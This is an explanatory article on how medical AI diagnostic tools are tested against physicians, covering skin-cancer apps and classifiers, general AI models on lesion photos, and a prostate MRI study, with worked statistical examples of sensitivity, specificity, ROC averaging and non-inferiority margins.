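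At a meeting in July 2022, the FDA's advisory panel agreed that performance thresholds should account for the harm from false positives as well as false negatives. Most members also thought that the FDA needed more information about real-world use before it could write such rules. The FDA disagreed, but it added a requirement to collect data after a device goes on sale. It can waive this requirement if the evidence from before the sale is strong enough.

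One commenter proposed that the 90% apply to the lower end of the confidence interval rather than to the observed sensitivity, but the order's wording does not include that condition. The difference would matter a good deal because a device that found 95% of the melanomas in its test would need about 140 melanomas to push the lower end above 90%, and DermaSensor's pivotal study had 29.

Whether DermaSensor would meet a 90% sensitivity threshold depends on which lesions count as dangerous and which ages are included. The device detected 82.8% of melanomas, or 87.5% of melanomas and highly atypical moles combined. Among patients aged 40 or over, the only group for whom the FDA allows its use, the combined figure was 37 of 41, or 90.2%.

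### Ten phone apps

At the time of the order, the FDA had not authorized any phone or web app that lets laypeople check their own skin for cancer. Such apps are available anyway. Murad Alam of Northwestern University and colleagues tested ten that were available in April 2026 and published the results in the Annals of Internal Medicine. They gave each app two photographs from each of 193 patients with a confirmed diagnosis. Eighty-three of the lesions were cancerous or precancerous and 110 were benign.

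*Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026), a report in the Russian science magazine N + 1, gives the apps' sensitivity as 42.2% to 96.4% and their specificity as 0% to 80%. The least sensitive app found 35 of the 83 concerning lesions, and the most sensitive found 80. Two apps reached 90% sensitivity and one reached 80% specificity, but none reached both.

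An app with a specificity of 0% flags every benign lesion, so its Youden's index cannot be above 0 even if it also finds every cancer. For melanoma alone, the apps' sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%. Two apps found every melanoma, but their specificity was 15% or less, so their index was at most 0.15. An advertisement could truthfully claim that such an app detected 100% of melanomas in an independent test, but advising every user to see a doctor about every lesion would also achieve 100% sensitivity.

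The test included only 20 melanomas, so each one changes an app's measured sensitivity by five percentage points. If an app finds all 20, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 84% to 100%. If it finds 18, the interval is 70% to 97%. Even if an app missed none, the test would need about 73 melanomas for the lower end of the interval to reach 95%.

Testing ten apps at once also makes it more likely that one will get a perfect score by chance. An app that detects 90% of melanomas in the long run has a 12% chance of finding all 20 in a test like this one. If ten such apps made their errors independently, there would be a 73% chance that at least one got a perfect score. Real apps probably misclassify some of the same photographs, which changes the odds, but a perfect score from the best of ten is still weaker evidence than one from an app chosen in advance.

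The specificities are more certain because they were measured on 110 benign lesions. But 43% of the lesions in the test were concerning, while people at home will mostly photograph harmless spots. None of the ten apps met both targets, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If 1% of the spots people photographed were concerning, even an app that met both exactly would raise 22 false alarms for every lesion it correctly flagged.

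False reassurance may be the greater danger. Physicians use DermaSensor on lesions they already find suspicious, and they can ignore a "Monitor" result. A person who gets a negative result from an app may never see a physician, so a missed cancer can do more harm.

### Naming a lesion and deciding what to do about it

People can also show a photograph to a general AI model. In October 2026 the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested two of the leading ones, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, against Inception v3, an image network that Google published in 2015 (Lynch, 2026, *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*). Lynch trained Inception v3 further on 68,011 skin images. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions of their models.

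The test used an ordinary close-up and a magnified image of each of 200 biopsied lesions from a public collection. Lynch chose 100 lesions that a physician should not discharge (melanomas, basal and squamous cell carcinomas, and actinic keratoses, which are precancerous) and 100 that were safe to discharge (moles and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless warty growths). The programs had to pick one of these six diagnoses for each lesion.

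| Correct first diagnosis | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lesions (200) | 84 | 85 | 125 |
| Melanoma (30) | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (25) | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (25) | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (20) | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole (50) | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (50) | 13 | 6 | 26 |

The old network's overall lead is too large to be luck, but the network may have benefited from training on images from the same archive through which the test collection was released. Lynch removed the test lesions and all other photographs of the same patients from the training data, so the network could not recognize a lesion it had seen before. It could still have learned what images in that archive tend to look like. The lead on melanoma alone is uncertain because there were only 30 cases, with a Wilson interval of 27%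 to 61% for the old network and 14% to 44% for GPT-6 Astra.

Lynch also asked the two general models whether each patient could safely go home with no treatment, biopsy or follow-up. For one thin melanoma on an ear, both classified the lesion as a seborrhoeic keratosis and rated discharge as safe, while the old network classified it as a melanoma. In another case, all three programs misclassified a seborrhoeic keratosis as something more serious. Both general models rated discharge as unsafe, so the patient would have had an unnecessary appointment but no missed cancer.

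A wrong diagnosis does harm only if it leads to a wrong decision, so programs can rank differently when scored on decisions instead of diagnoses. GPT-6 Astra identified only eight of the 30 melanomas, but it labeled another 14 as basal cell carcinoma, which still sends the patient to a specialist. The old network identified 13 and labeled 14 of the others as a mole or a seborrhoeic keratosis. If doctors discharged exactly the lesions each program classified as harmless, at least 22 of the 30 melanomas would stay under care with GPT-6 Astra and only 16 with the old network.

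Neither program has to work that way. Lynch asked the general models about discharge separately, and a developer can give the old network a threshold that stops it from discharging doubtful lesions even when its first diagnosis is harmless. The calculation shows only that the program with more correct diagnoses isn't necessarily safer. GPT-6 Astra's apparent advantage on melanoma comes partly from favouring one diagnosis, basal cell carcinoma, which it gave for 75 of the 200 lesions when only 25 were correct cases of it. It correctly identified just 29 of the 100 harmless lesions, against 63 for the old network. Like DermaSensor, it may miss fewer cancers by raising more false alarms.

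The lesions were also selected in the same way as DermaSensor's. Someone had found every mole in the collection worrying enough to remove, so all three programs would probably classify a larger share of ordinary moles as harmless.

*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a program called DERM went live across 18 hospital trusts in South East England in October 2026 and can discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist. The key figure for such a service is the share of discharged patients who turn out to have cancer. Measuring it requires follow-up or a second examination of people who were told they are fine. If nobody checks them, the program's score will not include the cancers it missed.

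## Skin image classifiers against panels of dermatologists, 2017 and 2026

Inception v3, the network that Lynch retrained in October 2026, had already been used in the best-known comparison between a skin classifier and dermatologists. In January 2017, researchers at Stanford University reported in Nature that a version of this network recognized skin cancer about as well as the dermatologists they tested. Their main figure shows a ROC curve for the network, a point for each dermatologist and one for the dermatologists' average. The average point understates the dermatologists' skill.

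In June 2026, a much larger study led from Lyon, France, compared 652 physicians with three models of different ages. The most experienced physicians were best at naming the diagnosis, while one of the models was best at separating benign from malignant lesions.

### The 2017 test

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, started with a network that could already sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They trained it further on about 127,000 skin images covering some 2,000 diseases. The network learned 757 narrow classes, such as melanoma without pigment, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the malignant classes to give each lesion a single score.

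They then ran three tests on lesions with a biopsy result. Two used ordinary photographs, and the third used dermoscopy, in which a physician views the lesion through an illuminated magnifying instrument.

| Test | Malignant | Benign | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinomas and seborrhoeic keratoses, photographs | 65 | 70 | 25 |
| Melanomas and moles, photographs | 33 | 97 | 22 |
| Melanomas and moles, dermoscopy | 71 | 40 | 21 |

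For each image, the dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. This is the decision they face in a clinic, but it makes their scores depend heavily on how cautious they are. A dermatologist who thinks a lesion has a 20% chance of being melanoma will sensibly biopsy it, and four times out of five that will count as a false positive. The dermatologists also judged whether each lesion was malignant or benign, and the results were similar.

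The network's AUC was above 0.91 in all three tests. Most of the dermatologists' points lay below its curve, and so did their average. But the curve shows the network's results at every threshold on the test images, so the comparison does not test the network at a single threshold chosen in advance.

The tests were also narrow. In the two melanoma tests, every lesion was either a melanoma or a mole, and the researchers used only the network's classes for pigment-cell lesions, so it could not classify a mole as a wart. The images did not reflect how common melanoma is. Esteva and colleagues describe them as a random selection from a larger set, but only 88 of the 1,010 dermoscopy images in that set were malignant. A simple random draw of 140 would have contained about 12 malignant lesions, but the test had at least 71, so the researchers must have drawn malignant and benign images separately.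 This doesn't bias sensitivity or specificity by itself, though dermatologists used to seeing mostly harmless moles may have applied a threshold suited to their usual patients.

In a less famous part of the study, the network and two dermatologists sorted images into more categories. With three broad categories (benign, malignant and not a growth), the network's accuracy was 72.1%, against 65.6% and 66.0% for the dermatologists. With nine categories, it was 55.4%, against 53.3% and 55.0%. Each dermatologist read 180 images per test, so their scores are uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Some of the reference diagnoses came from other dermatologists instead of a biopsy, and Esteva and colleagues called this comparison inconclusive.

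### What the average dermatologist's point measures

Suppose two equally skilled dermatologists differ in caution. The first has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and the second has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. They average 77.5% on both measures.

To see what either could do with a different threshold, we need a curve through both points. The standard textbook curve assumes that benign and malignant lesions produce two bell curves of suspicion with the same width. On such a curve, the following sum is the same at every threshold:

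z(sensitivity) + z(specificity) = constant

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For the first dermatologist, z(95%) + z(60%) = 1.645 + 0.253 = 1.898. The second dermatologist's two percentages are swapped, so the total is the same. At the threshold where sensitivity and specificity are equal, each contributes half of this, 0.949, which corresponds to 83%.

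| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious dermatologist | 95% | 60% |
| Same skill, balanced threshold | 83% | 83% |
| Dermatologist who seldom biopsies | 60% | 95% |
| Average of the two dermatologists | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The average lies 5.5 percentage points below the curve on both measures because ROC curves of this kind bulge towards the top left corner, so the midpoint between two points on the curve falls below it. The gap grows as the thresholds move further apart.

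Averaging can reverse a comparison. A program with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would beat the dermatologists' average on both. But if its curve has the same textbook shape, then at a specificity of 60% it finds only 92% of cancers, while the cautious dermatologist finds 95%. It also does worse than the other dermatologist at the other end of the curve. The program is less skilled than either dermatologist, yet it would come out ahead in a study that reported only averages.

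Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *Human Versus Machine*, name Esteva's study among several highly cited ones that compare people and programs by ROC analysis. They argue that averaging the readers always puts humans at a disadvantage. At each of the program's operating points, there could be a human reader who does slightly better than the program, and the average of those readers could still fall below the program's curve.

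That is true if the question is how well dermatologists can tell cancer from harmless lesions. But the average does describe what happens to patients. If they are equally likely to see either of the two dermatologists, 77.5% of those with cancer will get a biopsy and 77.5% of those without it will be reassured. Inconsistent thresholds harm patients, and a program that applied one threshold to everybody would avoid that harm, as would an agreement between the two dermatologists on when to biopsy.

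The objection also applies to only part of the 2017 result. Esteva and colleagues compared individual dermatologists with the curve as well, and most were below it. That comparison doesn't involve an average, although each dermatologist's point is imprecise. In the test with 33 melanomas, each one changes a dermatologist's sensitivity by three percentage points.

### A summary curve for the dermatologists

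The problem is common. *Docs are ROCs*, a 2020 article by the Australian radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner, cited a review in which more than 70% of the studies comparing medical AI with humans reported average sensitivity or specificity. Oakden-Rayner proposed treating each physician as a small study and using a method from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies. Studies of the same diagnostic test often use different thresholds, so statisticians who combine them fit a summary ROC curve through the results.

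The method converts sensitivities and specificities to the logarithms of their odds before fitting the curve. In the two-dermatologist example, a sensitivity of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. The midpoint on the logarithmic scale is √(19 × 1.5), or odds of about 5.3 to 1, which is a sensitivity of 84%. The specificities also average 84%. The conversion alone therefore gives an average close to the 83% found with the bell curves, instead of 77.5%. The full method also accounts for the number of physicians and how many cases each one read, so a curve based on four readers has a much wider margin of error than one based on 21.

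Oakden-Rayner applied this to the dermatologists in Esteva's study. Their published average was close to the inner edge of the summary curve's 95% confidence band, and only four dermatologists did worse, with points inside that edge. The average is a poor summary of the group because most of the dermatologists did better.

A better summary of the dermatologists' results doesn't by itself put them ahead of the network. A summary curve normally runs through the middle of the dermatologists' points, and Esteva and colleagues say that most of those points were below the network's curve. So the summary curve is probably also below the network's curve in the range the points cover. Outside that range, the summary curve's shape comes from the formula, and no dermatologist has shown that they can work at those thresholds.

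Merry and colleagues object to human ROC curves partly for this reason. Drawing one curve through many dermatologists' results also assumes that they differ only in caution, though they also differ in skill. Both objections apply to any comparison of AUCs between people and programs, including comparisons that favour the program.

Merry and colleagues prefer to keep each physician as a separate point and work out who does least harm for each combination of prevalence and relative severity of errors. The DermaSensor calculation follows the same logic, since the best policy depended on how many false alarms a missed cancer is worth. Merry and colleagues consider a comparison at matched sensitivity or specificity the best method in common use, but it usually covers only one or two operating points. Oakden-Rayner acknowledges that summary curves still underestimate performance in some simulations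 and don't fully reflect the uncertainty from testing every reader on the same images.

The 2017 result still shows that the network did at least as well as the dermatologists on three narrow tasks. The dermatologists' average point makes the network's lead look larger than it was.

### 652 physicians and three models

Luc Thomas, a dermatologist in Lyon, thought such contests were "kind of unfair to human beings". He said in an HMP Global Learning Network interview, *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, that students kept asking why they should learn the complicated signs of melanoma if a program could recognize it for them. His group already had an online test for teaching dermoscopy, which covered other cancers, harmless growths that resemble cancer, and rare tumours such as Merkel cell carcinoma, as well as melanomas and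 moles.

*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,117 cases from that test, each with an ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image and information about the patient. The 652 physicians each read 100 cases drawn at random within strata. Some took the test more than once, which gave 1,092 completed tests.

One of the three models was a convolutional neural network, the same broad type as Esteva's. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a foundation model, which is a large network that learns general features from a huge collection of images before being trained for a specific task. Yan, Yu and colleagues built PanDerm from more than two million skin images. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), they reported that it beat clinicians by 10.2% at detecting early melanoma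 from a series of images taken over time. Several of PanDerm's developers also took part in the French study, so careless use of the model is unlikely to explain its results there.

One version of PanDerm received only the dermoscopic image, and the other also received the photograph and the patient's information. The main measure was the share of cases assigned to the correct one of nine diagnostic categories.

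| | Correct category out of nine |
|---|---|
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Physicians with 1 to 3 years | 68.2% |
| Physicians with more than 10 years | 74.2% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Older network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photograph and patient information | 66.3% |

The abstract describes the 68.2% group as having "less than 3 years" of experience, but that group must exclude the beginners, because otherwise the average for all physicians could not be as low as 65.9%. Physicians with three to ten years of experience scored about the same as the better version of PanDerm.

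The experts' lead over that version is two percentage points. The standard deviation of their scores was 5.7 points, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about 36% of the tests taken by experts scored below PanDerm's average. Some of that spread is due to chance in which cases each test included. Thomas says that each AI system was tested 100,000 times, and PanDerm's scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, presumably because some sets of cases were harder than others. Even so, a patient who saw one of these experts at random would have a fair chance of seeing one who names fewer lesions correctly than PanDerm does.

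### Two questions and two rankings

The researchers also scored the AI and the physicians on classifying lesions as benign or malignant. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* gives specificity and balanced accuracy for the image-only version of PanDerm and for the physicians as a whole. It does not give sensitivity, which can be calculated by doubling the balanced accuracy and then subtracting the specificity.

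| | Balanced accuracy | Specificity | Sensitivity, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 0.82 | 94% | about 70% |
| All physicians | 0.65 | 65% | about 65% |

PanDerm's lead comes mostly from specificity. It raised false alarms on 6% of benign lesions, compared with 35% for the average physician. On average, physicians also seem to have missed slightly more cancers than PanDerm, so the published averages don't support the statement in Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) that physicians made up for their false alarms with higher sensitivity. The most experienced readers, however, did have the highest sensitivity of all.

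A hypothetical test of 40 malignant and 60 benign lesions shows how experts can do better on one question and a program on the other. Each reader names a diagnosis, and in this version that diagnosis determines whether the reader's answer counts as benign or malignant.

| | Expert | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 74 | 72 |
| Wrong diagnosis, but correctly benign or malignant | 2 | 13 |
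| Cancer called benign | 6 | 12 |
| Benign lesion called cancer | 18 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 70% |
| Specificity | 70% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The program names fewer lesions correctly than the expert, but nearly half of its mistakes would not count as mistakes on the simpler question of whether a lesion is benign or malignant. For example, it may call a seborrhoeic keratosis a mole, and both are benign. Nearly all of the expert's mistakes confuse benign and malignant lesions, mostly by calling a benign lesion malignant.

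Neither ranking shows who would be safer, because that depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. The expert in this example misses six fewer cancers and raises 15 more false alarms, so the expert does less harm if a missed cancer is more than 2.5 times as bad. In balanced accuracy, a missed cancer counts only 1.5 times as much as a false alarm, because there are 60 benign lesions and 40 malignant ones. Most physicians would probably consider a missed cancer well over 2.5 times as bad, and would prefer the expert despite the lower balanced accuracy.

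Distinguishing benign from malignant lesions matters most when a physician is deciding whether to biopsy a lesion or send the patient home. PanDerm's calculated sensitivity of 70% is a serious weakness for that decision, because it would call about three in ten malignant lesions benign. Given its AUC of 0.91, PanDerm could probably give up some specificity to catch more of them, but the balanced accuracy of 0.82 doesn't show how it would perform at a threshold set to do that.

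Naming the lesion matters more for deciding what to do next. Melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and Merkel cell carcinoma are all malignant, but they differ in how fast they spread and in how urgently and widely a surgeon has to operate. The exact name matters a great deal when the physician intends to treat without a biopsy or has to decide which patient to see first, but less when a biopsy will follow, because the pathologist will then supply it.

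The percentages for the two questions aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would be right about one time in nine on the diagnosis and half the time on benign or malignant. PanDerm's 72.2% on the harder question is further above chance than the physicians' 65% on the easier one. The nine-category score also depends on how the researchers defined the categories. If they had merged all harmless growths into one, mistaking a seborrhoeic keratosis for a mole would not have counted as an error, and the ranking on the main measure could have changed.

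### Does averaging explain the physicians' 0.65?

Averaging over readers with different thresholds doesn't distort the physicians' balanced accuracy in quite the same way as it distorts Esteva's average point. In the example with two dermatologists, each has a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, and so does their average. The figure correctly describes the decisions they made, but it is lower than the 83% they could have reached with a balanced threshold. A low balanced accuracy can therefore mean poor skill, an unbalanced threshold or both.

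Different thresholds alone could not plausibly explain the gap between 0.65 and 0.82. PanDerm's AUC was 0.91, as was that of the textbook curve through the two dermatologists. For readers on that curve to average 65% on both sensitivity and specificity, half of them would have to find 99% of cancers and clear only 31% of benign lesions, while the other half did the reverse. Hundreds of physicians would then have missed more than two thirds of the cancers in a skin cancer test.

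The ASCO Post also reports an AUC of 0.78 for a consensus of the human readers, compared with 0.91 for PanDerm. Choosing an unbalanced threshold doesn't lower the readers' AUC. On a textbook ROC curve with an AUC of 0.78, the best possible balanced accuracy is about 71%. Threshold choice could therefore explain perhaps six points of the 17-point gap, but not the rest.

The choice of readers probably matters more. Their median age was 33, and three quarters were 37 or younger, so the group must have included many trainees and recent graduates. Beginners identified 59.1% of lesions correctly, and experts 74.2%. The readers' average score is therefore a poor guide to what a patient can expect from an experienced dermatologist, however the researchers calculate it.

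The 0.65 is also odd. Anyone who names a lesion correctly has also classified it correctly as benign or malignant, so physicians should be at least as accurate at telling benign from malignant as they are at naming lesions. But the physicians named 65.9% of lesions correctly, and a sensitivity and specificity of about 65% give an accuracy of about 65% at any prevalence. The two figures could be consistent after rounding, but only if the physicians almost never confused one type of benign lesion with another or one type of cancer with another.

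More likely, the two scores come from different answers or different rules. For instance, if physicians gave a separate verdict on whether a lesion might be malignant, they could have named a mole correctly and still flagged it to be safe. The comparison with PanDerm would then partly be between a physician's caution and a program's best guess, much as it was when Esteva's dermatologists chose between a biopsy and reassurance.

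### When more information made the model worse

Physicians use a patient's age and a lesion's history and location to diagnose it. Giving PanDerm the ordinary photograph and this information lowered its accuracy on the nine categories from 72.2% to 66.3%. Its specificity rose from 94% to 97%, so a reader who looked only at false alarms would think the extra information helped.

*Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the researchers suspect the photographs lowered the model's performance, because it had learned from close-ups and the test photographs were taken from further away and showed more of the surroundings. This fits the result, but the model received the photographs and the patient information together. Testing it with each separately would show whether the photographs were the cause.

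Both versions of PanDerm also missed malignant lesions, which seemed to be concentrated on acral skin, mainly the palms, the soles and the area around the nails. Public image collections contain few acral melanomas, so the model may have had few examples to learn from. An average over all cancers can hide this gap, because a program may find nearly every melanoma on the back and still miss most of those on the foot.

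The gap could be larger elsewhere. Most of the patients were of European origin, and the test included few people with darker skin, among whom acral melanoma makes up a much larger share of melanomas. The physicians were mostly French, so the experts' lead may not hold for dermatologists with different training. The test included rare tumours and imperfect photographs, but everyone worked from images. A dermatologist in a clinic can also touch the lesion, compare it with the patient's other moles and ask whether it has changed.

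## Prostate MRI: software and radiologists at the same sensitivity or specificity

In most of the skin tests, physicians had little more than images to work from. PI-CAI, a large study of prostate MRI, compared one classifier with two groups of radiologists. One group read scans for the study with similarly limited information. The other had made the original decisions in hospital, where they knew the patient's history and could ask a colleague. The classifier did better than the study readers and about as well as the hospital radiologists.

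In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) set the classifier's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity or specificity before comparing them, so that differences in how readily each flagged cancer could not be mistaken for differences in skill.

### Suspicion on the scan and cancer in the tissue

Radiologists score prostate MRI with a system called PI-RADS, which rates each suspicious area from 1 to 5. A higher number means significant cancer is more likely. Men with a score of 3 or more usually go on to a biopsy, and men with a highest score of 1 or 2 often do not. PI-RADS measures suspicion, unlike the grade group, which comes from the tissue. It also leaves a lot to judgement. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists at Prostate Cancer Detection in MRI* (Saha, Twilt and colleagues, 2022), the study's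 published plan, puts agreement between radiologists below 50%.

"Clinically significant" cancer meant grade group 2 or higher. A man with group 1 cancer therefore counted as negative, and flagging his scan counted as a false positive.

If researchers count men without a biopsy as negative, a radiologist who clears a scan will rarely be marked wrong, because the man then usually has no biopsy that could reveal a missed cancer. PI-CAI required at least three years of follow-up for these men, and the median was five. For the Dutch centres, the researchers could search a national pathology register for later diagnoses. They also planned to take up to 40% of the test and tuning cases from an earlier study in which men with negative scans had biopsies anyway.

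If a man with a negative result turned out to have cancer during follow-up, an expert radiologist reviewed his original scan. The researchers counted him as a positive case if the cancer was definitely visible on it, and excluded him otherwise. They also excluded cancers that nobody could locate on the scan. These rules make the labels more reliable but remove some of the cancers that are hardest to see, so the study's sensitivities for both the classifier and the radiologists are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary clinic.

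### The classifier and the 62 readers

The classifier came from a competition. In *PI-CAI Challenge*, a discussion of the paper, the urologists Sayyid and Klaassen (2024) report that 809 people from 53 countries signed up and submitted 293 algorithms. The organizers retrained the best five on more than 9,000 scans and combined them with equal weight into one program, which gives each man a score from 0 to 100. Under the 2022 plan, they chose those five by their results on the same hidden scans used for the final test. Choosing them this way biases their test results upward, though with 1,000 test scans the effect is probably small.

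In the reader study, 62 radiologists from 45 centres in 20 countries each read a share of 400 scans online. Of the 400 scans, 133 showed significant cancer. The radiologists had a median of seven years' experience with prostate MRI, and none worked at the hospitals that supplied the scans.

Only the readers saw images taken with a contrast agent. Both the readers and the classifier had basic facts such as the patient's level of PSA, a blood marker that often leads to the scan. The readers did not have the patient's history and could not consult anyone.

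### Matching the threshold

When a PI-RADS score of 3 or more counted as positive, the readers averaged 89.4% sensitivity and 57.7% specificity. On 400 scans, that corresponds to finding 119 of the 133 significant cancers and raising 113 false alarms among the other 267 men.

Matching the radiologists' specificity means setting the classifier's threshold so that 57.7% of the 267 men without significant cancer score below it. The classifier then raises 113 false alarms, the same number as the radiologists, and the two can be compared on how many of the 133 cancers they detect. Saha and colleagues found that the classifier detected 6.8% more. That is eight extra men if the figure is a percentage of the radiologists' total, or nine if it means percentage points of sensitivity.

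When its threshold was set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, so that it flagged 89.4% of the cancers, the classifier raised 50.4% fewer false alarms than they did. It also flagged 20.0% fewer men with grade group 1 cancer, the men most at risk of treatment they don't need.

| | Significant cancers found (of 133) | False alarms (of 267) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 119 | 113 | 89.4% | 57.7% |
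| Classifier at the readers' specificity | 127 or 128 | 113 | about 96% | 57.7% |
| Classifier at the readers' sensitivity | 119 | 56 | 89.5% | 79.1% |

Sayyid and Klaassen give the classifier's specificity as 79.1%. The false-positive rate therefore drops from 42.3% to 20.9%, which is consistent with the published 50.4% reduction in false positives.

A hospital can't have both improvements in full because they require different thresholds, though a threshold in between would give part of each. The halved false alarms look far more impressive than the 6.8% partly because the two percentages are taken of different things. The readers missed only 14 cancers and the classifier missed five or six at the same specificity, so the 6.8% could equally be reported as about 60% fewer missed cancers.

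The readers' average point understates their skill, as the dermatologists' average did in Esteva's study, but the effect here seems modest. The readers' AUC was 0.86, and a textbook ROC curve with that area has a specificity of 61% at a sensitivity of 89.4%. Compared with that curve, the classifier would still raise about 46% fewer false alarms. Its AUC was also higher, at 0.91, with a lower limit of 0.02 for the difference. The planned method of averaging the readers' curves preserves the area under them, so differences in caution between readers don't lower the 0.86.

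The researchers used the test scans to find the matching thresholds, but a hospital has to set its threshold beforehand, and that threshold may not work as well on its own scans, as with the PANDA programs.

### The same classifier against routine care

All 1,000 test scans already had a reading from the hospital where the man was treated. Eighteen radiologists made these readings, and they could check the patient's history and consult colleagues. When a PI-RADS score of 3 or more counted as positive, their sensitivity was 96.1% and their specificity was 69.0%. At the same sensitivity, the classifier's specificity was 68.9%, or one more false alarm for every 1,000 men without significant cancer.

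The classifier's lead disappeared. Sayyid and Klaassen suggest that the hospital radiologists benefited from the history, from discussing difficult cases and from knowing their own scanning protocol. This is plausible, since physicians would expect a previous biopsy result or an earlier scan to help. But the study didn't vary these factors one at a time, so it can't show which mattered.

The reference standard may also have favoured the hospital radiologists, because their readings decided who had a biopsy and where the needle went. When they flagged a small tumour, a urologist sampled that spot. When only the classifier would have flagged it, the man had either no biopsy or one spread evenly over the prostate, which can miss a small tumour. Follow-up will have caught some of the missed cancers, but probably not all. This bias matters less in the reader study, because neither the classifier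 nor the 62 readers had directed any biopsies.

Differences in information don't account for the whole gap between the two groups of radiologists. The classifier's sensitivity was about 96% in both comparisons, but its specificity was 57.7% on the 400 scans and 68.9% on the 1,000. The same program used the same kinds of input each time, so the 400 scans were apparently harder, or chance made them look harder, which partly explains the study readers' lower scores. It can't explain why the classifier led in only one comparison, since the classifier and the radiologists read the same scans in each.

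Headlines have mostly been about the reader study. The press release from Radboudumc, the coordinating hospital, is titled *AI better detects prostate cancer on MRI than radiologists*. A later review, *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, gives the result as an AUC of 0.93 for the classifier against 0.86 for the readers. The classifier's figure comes from all 1,000 scans and the readers' from 400 of them, which makes the classifier's lead look 0.02 larger than it was.

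### What "non-inferior" means

Researchers can set a margin in advance, the largest loss they will accept, and test whether a new method could be worse than the existing one by more than that. They use a margin because a study always leaves some uncertainty and can't prove that two methods are exactly equal. In PI-CAI the margin was five percentage points of specificity (0.05). Usually, the new method is non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference, new minus existing, lies above −5 percentage points.

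Some invented results show how the verdicts work.

| Classifier's specificity minus radiologists' | 95% interval | Verdict with a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to +3 | Non-inferior |
| −3 | −4.5 to −1.5 | Non-inferior, although it is worse |
| −2 | −8 to +4 | Non-inferiority not shown |
| −8 | −10 to −6 | Inferior by more than the margin |

In the third row, the classifier might be anywhere from eight points worse than the radiologists to four points better. The study was too small to tell which, so it would be a mistake to call the classifier inferior. Only in the last row is it inferior by the agreed margin.

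PI-CAI's difference from routine care was −0.1 points, with a lower limit of about −4, which meets the usual test for non-inferiority. Sayyid and Klaassen call the classifier non-inferior, but the PI-CAI abstract states that non-inferiority "was not confirmed", and The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* repeats this. The sources disagree because of an extra condition. Sayyid and Klaassen explain that the difference also had to be greater than zero.

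The extra condition is hard to defend, because a margin is meant to tolerate a small deficit. A classifier exactly as good as the radiologists would score slightly below them about half the time, and would then fail no matter how many men the study included. The researchers were right to follow the rule they had set beforehand, but "not confirmed" does not mean that the classifier was worse.

The study got this close to a clear answer because the classifier and the radiologists judged the same men. Each specificity on its own is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. If the two figures had come from different groups of men, the uncertainties would combine to

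√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5.0 points

and the lower limit would have been about −5.1, just outside the margin, instead of −4.

With the same men on both sides, a scan that is hard for everybody lowers both scores and leaves the difference alone. Only the men on whom the classifier and the radiologist disagree affect it. Suppose each clears 690 of 1,000 men without significant cancer, and they disagree on 180, with each right about 90 of them. The difference is then uncertain by

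1.96 × √180 / 1,000 ≈ 2.6 points

compared with 4.1 points for two separate groups of 1,000. The advantage depends on their tending to make mistakes on the same scans. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 428 men and pairing would gain nothing.

### Did the result hold?

Later studies mostly tested other programs, and their results against routine readings look more like PI-CAI's tie than its win. The 2025 British study *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* tested a commercial program on 252 men and found an AUC of 0.91, against 0.95 for radiologists supported by a hospital team. FMAI Hub's *AI Rivals Doctors at Spotting Prostate Cancer* gives the sensitivities as 95% for the program and 99% for the radiologists, a difference of about three cancers in a group this size.

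The British researchers also called their program non-inferior, but they used a margin of ten points. With a deficit of four points, the program would have met PI-CAI's five-point margin only if the uncertainty were below one point, and 252 men are far too few for that. However, the researchers assumed that men with a negative scan and no biopsy had no significant cancer. This favours the radiologists, so the true gap may be smaller than the published one.

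*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* studied 959 men at a referral centre, 830 of whom had significant cancer. It shows the problem with comparing software and radiologists without matching their thresholds.

| PI-RADS 3 or more | Radiologists | Licensed program |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.0% | 91.3% |
| Specificity | 20.9% | 37.2% |
| Accuracy | 85.9% | 84.0% |
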